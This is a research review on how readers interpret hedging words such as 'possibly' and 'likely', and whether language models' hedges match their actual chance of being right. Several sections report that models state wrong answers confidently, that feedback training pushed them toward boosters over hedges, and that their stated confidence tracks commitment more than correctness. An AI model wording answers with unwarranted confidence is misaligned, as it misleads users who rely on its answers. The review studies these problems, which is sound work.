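People who interpreted the hedge the same way gave almost the same estimate for both conditions. The overall average was higher for deafness because far more people took the hedge about deafness as tact. If only 17% had done so, the average for deafness would have been about 0.17 × 74 + 0.83 × 55, or 58%, slightly below insomnia. The 295 participants who heard doubt in both statements gave average estimates of 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

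The figures fit the explanation very well, but they don't prove it. Participants chose between tact and doubt after giving their ratings, so some may have given a high number for another reason and then explained it as tact. The experiment also tested only one word, and Bonnefon and Villejoubert expect fewer people to hear tact in "probable" than in "possible".

It is reasonable to hear a hedge as tact when speakers do soften bad news. Bonnefon and Villejoubert cite an analysis of American English in which 39% of probability terms served politeness rather than expressing likelihood. A user who asks an assistant about a worrying symptom has to judge whether it is also softening bad news, and could be wrong either way. A user who thinks the assistant is only reporting a chance may read "possibly" as about 55%, while one who thinks its developers trained it to break bad news gently may read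 it as nearly 75%.

### Phrases that point toward or away from an event

"It's possible" and "it's not certain" both leave a question open, but the first emphasizes that something may happen and the second that it may not. The Norwegian psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen named this property directionality. Teigen (2025) recalls illustrating it with one forecaster who called it "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October and another who called it "not quite certain". The second forecaster may well have had the higher probability in mind, even though "not quite certain" sounds more discouraging.

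Researchers can find a phrase's direction by asking people to continue a sentence after "because". In *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022), Teigen explains that people justify saying a tennis player has a "chance" of winning by citing her own strengths, but justify saying her win is "uncertain" by citing her opponent's. Direction doesn't depend on how high the probability is, since people tend to give reasons in favor even for "a slight possibility". It also doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good, since "a high risk of death" points toward death.

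Teigen and Brun showed in 1999 that the direction of a probability phrase can change the advice people give. Participants read about Marianne, a migraine patient considering a new and controversial treatment. Nearly all of those told there was "some possibility" that it would help said they would advise her to try it, compared with only a third of those told it was "quite uncertain" that it would help. People take both phrases to mean a chance of roughly 30% to 35%. Another group saw only numerical probabilities, and 58% of them recommended the treatment.

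Readers in the Dutch survey put "uncertain" at about the same level as "maybe", but an assistant's choice between them may still change what the reader does.

Readers can be right to respond to direction, because speakers often choose it for a reason. In research that Teigen reviews, people typically described a probability that had risen from 30% to 60% as "probable", and one that had fallen from 90% to 60% as "not certain". A listener who hears "not certain" can reasonably infer that the speaker had expected more or is advising caution. With an assistant, this inference is justified only if the model uses these phrases in a similar pattern. If it writes "it's not certain" in one answer and "it's possible" in the next just for variety, a reader like Marianne will mistake the difference in wording for a recommendation.

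Direction also affects how people combine opinions. When two financial analysts call a profit "rather likely", people tend to conclude that it is "quite likely". When both call a rise "not completely certain", people conclude that the chance is lower than either analyst suggested. A user who checks a hedged answer with a second assistant could therefore become more or less confident depending on how the two assistants phrase the same level of doubt.

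### "Likely" when the answer is a quantity

Most research on hedging words concerns events that either happen or don't. Many questions to assistants are about amounts instead, such as a price, a delivery time or a number of calories. *What is a "likely" amount?* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) reports six studies with 2,228 people, which found that people use "likely" for the most typical amounts, even when the chance of getting one of those amounts is small.

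Several of the studies used a bar chart of possible costs for a Norwegian road, whose highest bar was at £100–110 million. In one study, participants judged whether four cost ranges were "likely" or "not likely", and a separate group estimated each range's probability.

| Cost of the road | Actual chance in the chart | Share who called it "likely" | Average estimate of the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
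| Below £80 million | 17% | 24% | 31% |
| £90–120 million | 42% | 95% | 57% |
| £100–110 million | 15% | 88% | 55% |
| Above £130 million | 18% | 28% | 37% |

Each of the four ranges had less than a 50% chance, but no participant called all four "not likely". The narrow range in the middle had the smallest chance, yet nearly nine in ten people called it "likely". People also gave it almost the same probability as the range three times as wide.

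Difficulty reading the chart doesn't seem to explain this. In another study, the researchers printed the percentage above each bar, and 43 people chose only the middle bar as the "likely" cost. That bar was labeled 16%, but only ten of them gave a probability of 15% or 16%, and most gave one above 50%. In the last study, which used exam scores, participants who correctly answered three questions about the chart used "likely" the same way as those who made mistakes.

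People also called the most probable outcome "likely" when it wasn't in the middle of the range. The exam scores peaked at 7 out of 8. A score of 7 and a score from 1 to 4 each had a 25% chance, but 65% of people called the first "likely" and only 20% called the second "likely". The same happened with options that had no natural order. When 25 of 100 possible exam questions were about the UK, 89% of people called a question about the UK "likely". An assistant choosing among many candidate answers could also use "likely" in this sense, for a best guess that is probably wrong.

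Suppose a homeowner asks what a new bathroom will cost, and the assistant answers, "It will likely cost £10,000 to £11,000." If the possible costs follow the same pattern as the road's, with thousands of pounds in place of tens of millions, this is the most typical range, but the bathroom has only a 15% chance of falling within it. Most people would use "likely" in the same way, to name the most typical range. A homeowner who reads "likely" as about 73%, its usual value, leaves a 27% chance that the cost falls outside the range. If they split this evenly between lower and higher costs, they see about a 14% chance of paying more than £11,000. The actual chance is 43%, so a homeowner with exactly £11,000 to spend is about three times as likely to run short as they think.

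The range of £8,000 to £13,000 covers only 65% of the possible costs. The assistant would have to give a wider range to justify a reading of 73%, but people tend to find such wide ranges uninformative, so it may give a narrow one to be helpful.

Other hedges also change meaning when they describe amounts. Teigen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people saw a chart of batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. Participants found it most natural to say that 3.5 hours was "possible" and that 4 hours, which no battery reached, was "unlikely". So although "possible" on its own suggests a chance near the middle of the scale, in "it's possible that the repair will take five hours" it may mark the longest time the writer can imagine.

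### Hedges in other languages

A hedge can also be weaker in one language than in another. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) compared English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They gave GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, all released in 2024, the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each language. Because models rarely express confidence unless asked, the prompts included example answers with phrases of certainty and uncertainty. Three speakers of each language then rated the phrases, which the researchers sorted into weak ("it could be"), moderate ("I believe it is") and strong ("it is definitely").

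Among GPT-4o's answers that contained such a phrase, the phrase was weak in 59% of the Japanese answers, compared with 4% of the English and 9% of the French. It was strong, or a booster, in 42% of the English answers, 53% of the German and 80% of the Mandarin. These differences broadly match what linguists have found among human speakers. The percentages don't show how often the model hedges in ordinary use, partly because GPT-4o often didn't follow the examples. It added a phrase to 77% of its Japanese answers, but to only 29% of its English answers and 23% of its Mandarin answers.

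To study readers, the researchers recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak phrases in it. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages. For each question, they saw only the opening of an AI's response, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to use the response or look the answer up.

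French and German hedges had about the same effect as English ones, but people relied more on every type of phrase, including weak ones, in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues suggest that frequent hedging in Japanese makes each hedge less noticeable. GPT-4o's most common weak phrases in Japanese included sentence endings that mean little more than "I think". Readers who see these after most answers have little reason to treat one as a warning.

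The researchers also estimated the risk from boosters. They multiplied the share of boosted answers that people relied on by the share of GPT-4o's boosted answers that were wrong:

| Language | Relied on boosted answers | Boosted answers that were wrong | Relied on and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

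The last column is a rough guide, since it combines people's choices about geography with a model's mistakes on exam questions. It also covers only boosted answers and doesn't account for how common they are in each language, so it can't show whether Japanese readers accept more wrong answers in total.

A developer can't assume that an assistant's hedges, tested on English speakers, will have the same effect once translated. A "maybe" that prompts an English reader to look something up may not prompt a Japanese reader to do so. Some dictionary equivalents may also differ in strength. The English raters classed "it is likely" as moderate, while the German raters classed its usual translation, "es ist wahrscheinlich", as weak. But different people rated each language, and raters within a language agreed only moderately, so this single difference could be due to chance. Translation doesn't always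 change a word's strength, since people give the Dutch word for "likely" almost the same number, on average, as the English one.

Many people also use assistants in a second language. Teigen cites research on speakers of Chinese and English who responded more strongly to a phrase's direction in their native language than in their second. For them, "it's quite uncertain" would be a weaker warning in the second language, even if they knew what the words meant. This effect may have influenced the bilingual experiment too, but it is unlikely to explain the Japanese result by itself, because the French and German groups also read in two languages and didn't rely more on hedged answers in either language.

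## How people judge an AI's answer from its wording

An assistant usually adds an explanation to a hedge, often in a friendly tone, and people who don't know the subject have little else to judge the answer by. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well readers can tell right answers from wrong ones using only this text.

### What readers learn from an ordinary explanation

In the experiments, 301 people in the United States each judged a model's answers to 40 questions. Some participants saw multiple-choice exam questions in ten subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions, answered by a small version of GPT-4o. For 122 participants, each answer came with a default explanation, which the model wrote when simply asked to explain its answer.

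These readers could barely tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing would score 0.5 and the models' own confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. Very little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful reached the readers.

Readers were also overconfident. On the exam questions, their calibration error was 0.26 when judging GPT-3.5's answers and 0.29 when judging PaLM 2's, while the models' own errors were 0.10 and 0.15. The errors were much closer on trivia, at 0.17 for readers and 0.14 for the model.

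Some of this overconfidence could come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered all levels of model confidence about equally, which meant including more hard ones than usual. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a large trivia sample but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, and participants had no way of knowing this. However, PaLM 2 did almost as well on the selected questions (50%) as on the full exam set (51%), and its readers had the largest calibration error. So an unusually hard set of questions can't be the main explanation.

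Thinking they knew the topic didn't help people either. Among those who read GPT-3.5's explanations, people who rated their own expertise above 50% had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Nine ways to word the same answer

The other 179 participants read answers in nine styles. The researchers prompted the models to express three levels of confidence ("sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure"), each in a long explanation, a short explanation and a single sentence without explanation, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the single sentences had about nine. Each question appeared in all nine styles, but each participant saw it in only one.

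Readers' estimates fell from "sure" to "somewhat sure" and again to "not sure" for all three models. The evidence for each drop was very strong, with the data more than 100 times as probable if the difference was real as if there was none. This suggests that people adjust their estimates when an assistant hedges. But the test was easy, because all three phrases use "sure" and their order is obvious. It doesn't show that readers would rank "could", "might" and "I believe" the way a developer intended.

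The hedges also came with weaker arguments. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the right answer was their velocity. When told to be unsure, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Its short version ended by naming a different option as correct. A reader who trusted these answers less may have been reacting to the faulty physics as well as to the hedge.

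Readers also gave higher estimates to long explanations than to short ones, and to short ones than to bare sentences. But the extra text didn't help them spot mistakes. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare sentences, and the data favored no difference by about four to one. Steyvers and colleagues concluded that people were reading superficially and treating length as a sign of accuracy. If so, when an assistant says "I'm not sure" and then gives three paragraphs of explanation, the explanation may partly offset the warning.

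### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

In these nine styles, the hedges had nothing to do with the model's actual confidence. The researchers next asked what would happen if they did. They used a simple rule with two cutoffs, θ₁ and θ₂, applied to the model's confidence p:

- "not sure" if p ≤ θ₁
- "somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- "sure" if p > θ₂

For GPT-3.5 the cutoffs were 0.65 and 0.75, so an answer with a confidence of 0.60 would get "not sure" and one with 0.80 would get "sure". The table compares readers' estimates under this rule with those of people who saw default explanations.

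| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC: model's confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC: readers, default wording | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC: readers, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error: model's confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error: readers, default wording | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error: readers, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

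Matched wording closed 35% to 65% of the gap in AUC between readers and models. For GPT-4o, readers became better calibrated than the model, which tended to be underconfident about trivia.

Steyvers and colleagues simulated this rule using estimates they had already collected, so no one used an assistant that followed it. They kept only the estimates where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. If the model's confidence was 0.60, for example, they kept the estimates from people who had seen "not sure" and dropped the rest. Participants saw the three levels about equally often, so this kept roughly a third of the data.

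The researchers also chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on that same data, which makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be with new readers. But averaged over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.65 and the calibration error 0.20, both better than with default wording. Another 81 people read default explanations that the models had rewritten to sound more sure or less sure, and matching the wording to the models' confidence gave similar gains.

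Better estimates didn't lead to better answers. After judging each exam answer, participants chose an option themselves, and 82% of the time they picked the model's. Those who saw GPT-3.5's answers were right 51% of the time, about as often as the model (52%). They were no more accurate on the answers with matched wording.

This isn't surprising for questions with four options. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, a reader who rejects it and picks another option at random has a (1 − p)/3 chance of being right, which is better only when p is below one quarter. The model chooses the option to which it assigns the highest probability, so its confidence is at least one quarter. A reader who knew a well-calibrated model's exact confidence, but nothing about the subject, would therefore never improve their chances by switching.

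When participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time. Picking another option at random would have been right 20% of the time, so they did know a little, but they would have done better by keeping the model's answer, which was right in 39% of those cases. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps readers mainly when they can check it, and these participants had only their own knowledge to check it with.

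### The same phrase in a different setting

In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) let people look answers up. They reused their game about capital cities, showing players only the start of each response, such as "I'm certain it's...". This time they kept the phrases the same and changed the setting. Each of their three experiments had 50 players.

In one experiment, players interacted with two AI agents that used identical phrases, except that one began half its responses with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" Players rated the greeting agent 33% warmer and 8% more competent, but relied on it only 1.7% more. The most effective greeting raised reliance by 2.9%, and "I'm here to help" had no clear effect.

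The paper's summary gives a much larger figure, that people rely 30% more on models they see as more competent. This figure compares players grouped by how much more competent they found the greeting agent. Players who found it more competent also relied on it more, but the greeting may not have caused either difference. Players might have decided to rely on the agent first and rated it as more competent afterwards.

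A second experiment varied the phrases an agent used alongside moderate hedges like "I'm pretty sure it's...". The confident agent also used phrases that express certainty, while the hesitant agent also used weak phrases like "it could be...". Players relied on the confident agent's moderate hedges 52% of the time and the hesitant agent's 57% of the time. The same hedge apparently sounds more confident when the speaker is usually less certain.

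However, players rated the hesitant agent less competent, and 40% were willing to work with it again, compared with 74% for the confident agent.

The third experiment changed the subject. Players met five agents, each answering questions in a different field:

| Subject | Relied on boosters | Relied on moderate hedges | Relied on weak phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 90% | 59% | 15% |
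| Abstract algebra | 87% | 60% | 12% |
| Philosophy | 89% | 53% | 6% |
| World religion | 84% | 51% | 7% |
| Law | 83% | 50% | 7% |

Players relied on hedged answers more often in mathematics and algebra than in the other subjects. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because people still think of computers as good at calculation. But the questions differed between subjects, so players may have been responding to the questions themselves. For example, someone who can't follow an algebra problem may see little point in promising to look it up.

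Replacing a booster with a weak phrase lowered reliance by more than 70 percentage points in every subject, while changing the subject moved it by ten points or less. But the game exaggerates the importance of wording, because players couldn't see the answer itself and had almost nothing to judge except the phrase. Their scores also didn't affect their pay.

### Replaying the game with simulated players

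In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tried to reproduce the results by having language models play the game in place of people. If this worked, developers could test a new assistant's wording without recruiting anyone.

The simulated players were poor substitutes for human ones. One small model looked up every answer, whatever the phrase. Another relied on weak phrases 66% to 93% of the time, while people did so at most 15% of the time. Its reliance rates came closer to the human rates when the researchers gave it descriptions of different people to imitate, but they still differed by 20 percentage points on average.

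Another model, Mistral Small, was off by an average of 8.3 points when estimating the differences between subjects. Assuming no differences would have given an error of 4.6 points. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with another 50 people would give an error of about 3.5 points. They tested only open models of up to 72 billion parameters, so more capable models might do better.

The failure shows that these models don't behave like the human players, but it isn't evidence against the original findings. Adding "I'm happy to help!" raised simulated reliance by 0 to 9 points, depending on the model. Wang and Hu couldn't compare this with people's choices because Zhou and colleagues hadn't released the individual trials.

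Their analysis does help show which differences between subjects are likely to be real. The table above allows 30 comparisons between two subjects, ten for each type of phrase. Wang and Hu found that only eight of these differences were clearly larger than chance would produce. All eight were between mathematics or algebra and philosophy, religion or law, and all involved hedges rather than boosters. The exact count is uncertain because the calculation treats each choice as independent, although each player made many.

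### Whether a hedge reads differently from an AI than from a person

Most research on what hedges mean used sentences attributed to people or to no one in particular. Readers might interpret the same words differently when they come from an AI. For instance, they might doubt that software hedges to be tactful, and so take its "possibly" more literally than a doctor's. A direct test would show everyone the same hedged sentence and tell half of them that a person wrote it and the other half that an AI did. There is little evidence of this kind. The closest studies vary the speaker but measure how confident or credible the speaker seems, rather than how readers interpret the hedge.

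HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* describes a study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming in which participants watched either humans or AI systems make decisions, then judged how confident the decision maker was each time. They rated those who responded quickly as more confident. Euro Security's *When machines seem more credible than humans* (2026) adds that people rated answers from AI systems as more credible than identical answers from humans.

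If that advantage carries over to hedged answers, an AI's "probably" would persuade people more than a person's. The finding about speed is a concern even for answers without hedges. People often answer quickly because they know the answer, but a chatbot's speed depends largely on its hardware and the length of its reply.

Dolan's *People trust human nurses more than AI* (2026) describes another study, in which participants found health advice more credible from nurses than from AI, though the advice itself often mattered more than who gave it. Health advice is very different from the decisions in Colombatto and Fleming's task, so both results could be right, but together they don't support a general rule that people believe machines more.

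Experiments by Zhou and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on whether people read an AI's hedges the way they read a person's. Greetings made the AI agent seem both warmer and more competent, whereas the researchers note that people who seem warmer tend to seem less competent. But the change in how players read "pretty sure" resembles the result of an earlier study they cite, in which listeners quickly adjusted to how a particular person used words of uncertainty. Without a direct test, numbers from studies of human speech are only a reasonable starting point for estimating how people read an AI's hedges.

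### Friendly and talkative chatbots

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, also found that people judged false health information more credible when a chatbot was more conversational. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes the experiment. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent the chatbot one question from a prepared list and received false information in reply, in either a more or a less conversational style. One reply claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

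The researchers also gave some participants a way to verify the reply. Different groups saw a small warning icon, a button they had to click before continuing, an optional button, or nothing. The icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it. People who choose to check are probably more skeptical to begin with, so checking doesn't account for all of their lower trust.

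This experiment measured trust rather than reliance. The results show that a conversational style can make a false claim more convincing, but because every reply was false, they don't show whether it makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found a similar effect when people used chatbots to search for information. Participants agreed more with a warm chatbot's incorrect answers, even though they had fact-checking tools. Whether they used the tools depended on the person, with some always checking and others never checking. Advice to "verify this" is wasted on people who never check, because a hedge can only lead them to reject an answer or believe it less firmly.

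The greetings studied by Zhou and colleagues had a much smaller effect on reliance. But a greeting is only one sentence, while a conversational or warm style can run through the whole reply. The players in their study also never saw the completed answer, so a friendly tone could not make a false claim more convincing.

### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

People are much less likely to say "I don't know" when an AI's answer is available. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the AI they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

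Some participants had no AI. Others could ask an AI for advice or, in the last experiment, saw its advice automatically. When money was at stake, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and declining cost nothing.

| Experiment | How the advice appeared | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, from a live model | No | 36% | 6% |
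| 1b | On request, written in advance | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | On request | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | On request | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | On request | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | On request | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | Automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

The second experiment also asked people how confident they were in their answers. Without money at stake, AI advice raised average confidence from 30 to 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. With money at stake, confidence rose from 38 to 74 and correct answers fell from 33% to 17%.

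The payments work as they do in the capital-city game, so answering makes sense only when the chance of being right is above 50%. If a confidence of 74 means a 74% chance, people with AI advice expected to gain almost 5 cents per answer. But 17% of their answers were correct, so they lost more than 6 cents per answer and would have done better to decline every question.

Money made people more careful. In the third experiment, which reminded them of the payments before every question, they asked for advice 4.5 times out of six, compared with 5.3 when nothing was at stake. They also declined to answer more often, but far less than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected AI advice to weaken the effect of the payments on declining, but found no sign that it did.

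People's greater willingness to answer may have been sensible reliance on a good tool, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been, because the advice was wrong. The participants weren't told that the questions had been chosen to make the AI fail, and their past experience may have given them good reason to trust it.

Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, often answered these questions correctly, except for the hardest one. The experiments show how people respond to a wrong answer, but they don't measure how often ordinary assistants mislead people.

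They also didn't vary the wording of the advice, so they can't show whether "I'm not sure, but" before a wrong answer would have led more people to decline.

*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment in which 440 people received computer recommendations that disagreed with their own judgments. Advice presented as coming from AI was linked to lower confidence, especially among people who rejected it. These participants already had a view, while many people facing an obscure film question had none. An assistant may raise people's confidence when it tells them something they didn't know and lower it when it disagrees with what they already think.

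## Whether a model's hedges match its chance of being right

Hedges help readers only if they appear mostly in wrong answers. To check whether they do, researchers convert the wording into a number and compare it with something they can count.

### How researchers test a hedge

The simplest test compares a model's hedges with its accuracy, for example by measuring the share of "I'm certain" answers that are right. Readers most want to know this share, but it doesn't show whether a bad result comes from the model's knowledge or its wording.

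Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compared the wording with the model's own consistency instead. They defined the "decisiveness" of a claim as the probability that someone would give it judging only by the response. A language model estimated this number, and its estimates for common phrases roughly matched the University of Illinois survey. To measure model confidence, they asked the same question 20 more times and took the share of new answers that didn't contradict the original. The score for a single claim is

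faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model writes "I think Obama was born in 1961, but I'm not sure", and 12 of the 20 new answers agree, so its confidence is 0.6. If the wording has a decisiveness of 0.5, the answer scores 0.9, while a plain "1961", with a decisiveness of 1, would score 0.6. Needless hedging also lowers the score. If all 20 answers had agreed, the hedged version would have scored 0.5.

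To compare models, Yona and colleagues sort answers into ten bins by confidence, average the scores in each bin, and then average the bins. Otherwise a model that was confident about nearly everything could score well without ever hedging. On this measure, a model that never hedges scores 0.5, which they use as the baseline.

However, a model can score above 0.5 with hedges that carry no information. If it attached "about even" to every answer, its decisiveness would always be 0.5. This differs by 0.25 on average from confidence levels spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the model would score 0.75. Hedges unrelated to confidence cannot average more than that. A score between 0.5 and 0.75 may therefore mean only that a model hedges more, not that it hedges the answers it is less confident in.

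A model can also be consistently wrong. If it gives the same wrong birth year every time, it has a confidence of 1, and stating that year without a hedge counts as perfectly faithful. Model confidence is still worth passing on to readers, because in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues it separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers could.

### Why the models of 2023 rarely hedged

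In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues gave 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models available in 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and LLaMA-2. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the answers contained any hedge or booster. When asked to indicate their certainty, most models used boosters more often than hedges.

About 47% of the boosted answers were wrong, compared with 68% of the hedged ones. The wording therefore carried some information, but answers with boosters such as "I'm certain" were only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. In the capital-city game, a player who relied on answers this accurate would, on average, gain 0.06 points per boosted answer and lose 0.36 points per hedged one.

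Zhou and colleagues traced the shortage of hedges to training on human feedback. In this training, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 models they examined used more hedges than boosters before this training, but boosters outnumbered hedges afterwards.

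The researchers also had one open reward model score phrases such as "I think it's" as responses to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86. In the human comparisons used to train that model, hedges appeared in 5.0% of the texts people rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters seem to have disliked hedges rather than favored boosters.

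Human raters showed only a slight preference against hedged answers, and the answers they compared also differed in other ways. Some raters may have rejected an answer because it was weak rather than because it was hedged. But an assistant trained on thousands of such choices can still develop a strong habit of avoiding hedges from a slight preference.

### Whether newer hedges reflect the model's confidence

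Yona and colleagues tested versions of GPT and Gemini and found that, with an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, even when they contradicted themselves on repeated questions. The models scored 0.52 to 0.57. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra, but the hedges were only weakly related to confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models, but a model could also score in that range by hedging indiscriminately.

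A hedge that fails this test could still be useful if the model used it consistently enough for readers to learn what it meant. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for this consistency. They had the models answer 11 sets of questions, hedging when uncertain, and then calculated the average confidence associated with each phrase.

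For GPT-5, the model's average confidence when it used a phrase predicted its confidence in new sentences with an error of 0.11 on the same set of questions and 0.26 on a different set. So what a reader learned about GPT-5's use of "perhaps" on one subject wouldn't apply well to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases had nearly identical averages, which makes large errors less likely.

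Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across question sets, but largely because the rankings included plain statements. When Liu and Cohan removed these, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these models, the presence of a hedge is a more dependable signal than its wording.

Numerical confidence ratings have a similar problem. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On multiple-choice questions, they compared each rating with the probability the model gave to its chosen option. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135. Models trained to follow instructions, as assistants are, also had a higher average calibration error than the versions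 without that training (0.29 against 0.19). The instruction-trained models tended to give high ratings to everything, so their ratings do little to help a reader tell stronger answers from weaker ones.

### Whether reasoning models do better

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, often with remarks such as "wait, let me check that", which look like careful doubt. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether this apparent doubt matches the model's confidence at each step.

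They compared two small models with versions that other researchers had trained further on worked solutions in mathematics and science. The table shows results on graduate-level science questions, with confidence estimated from the models' internal activity:

| Model | Decisiveness | Model confidence | Faithfulness | Typical length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 800 |
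| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 7,300 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 800 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 8,100 |

Reasoning training made both models sound much less certain while their confidence rose slightly. They seem to have learned to sound hesitant from the worked solutions without connecting hesitation to doubt. The original models' high scores aren't especially reassuring either, because a model that is confident and sounds confident scores well whether or not it is right. Each score is also an average over only the range of confidence that model used, so these scores aren't comparable with the 0.5 baseline above.

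Larger reasoning models had mixed results. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, QwQ-32B answered 11% correctly, but its reasoning had an average decisiveness of 0.55. Results also depended on how the researchers measured confidence. Across whole chains of reasoning, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence based on word probabilities, but only at 0.10 with confidence based on resampling. This gap makes it hard to say how faithful any one model is. These figures describe the reasoning, which many readers skip, and a final answer could be worded quite differently.

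### Confidence as willingness to stand by an answer

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether a model's reported confidence reflects its commitment to an answer, though readers naturally take "90% confident" as a 90% chance that the answer is right. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, either on a labeled ten-step scale or from 0 to 100. It later received its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". The model rated its confidence before being told about this choice.

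Kumaran then calculated two AUCs for each rating. One measured how well the rating separated right answers from wrong ones, and the other measured how well it separated answers the model later kept from those it withdrew. In four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, the labeled ratings had an AUC of only 0.53 to 0.65 for correctness. Their AUC for keeping or withdrawing the answer was typically 0.13 higher. For numeric ratings the typical gap was 0.20, and for the probability the model gave to its chosen option it was only about 0.02.

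This gap remained after Kumaran removed the part of the rating that the option probabilities could account for. The rest of the rating still predicted whether the model would withdraw its answer, but was close to useless for predicting whether the answer was right. The test was needed because a simple cutoff could also produce a gap. If the model withdrew every answer rated below some cutoff, the rating would predict withdrawal better than correctness, even if it reflected only evidence about correctness. Four reasoning models showed the same split between choice and correctness.

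These ratings are still somewhat useful to readers, because the models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones. But a rating of "90% confident" from these models is stronger evidence that the assistant would repeat its answer than that 90% of such answers are right. Kumaran asked for the ratings directly, so hedges that a model writes unprompted may follow a different pattern.

### Models as readers of hedges

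Assistants also read other people's hedges, for example when summarizing an article. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign numbers to 11 probability words. They compared the answers with the averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled from human studies.

The models ranked the words in the same order as people did, and their probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" were almost identical to people's. They gave most other words somewhat higher probabilities than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. The models' averages for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96%, compared with 85% for people.

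If models give these words the same meaning when writing as when reading, people will tend to underestimate the probabilities an assistant means. For example, an assistant that writes "side effects are unlikely" may mean a higher chance than the patient imagines. However, the human averages come from 1990 or earlier, and the choice of studies may explain some of the difference. In the more recent Dutch survey, people's answers for "possible" peaked near 50%, close to the models' average.

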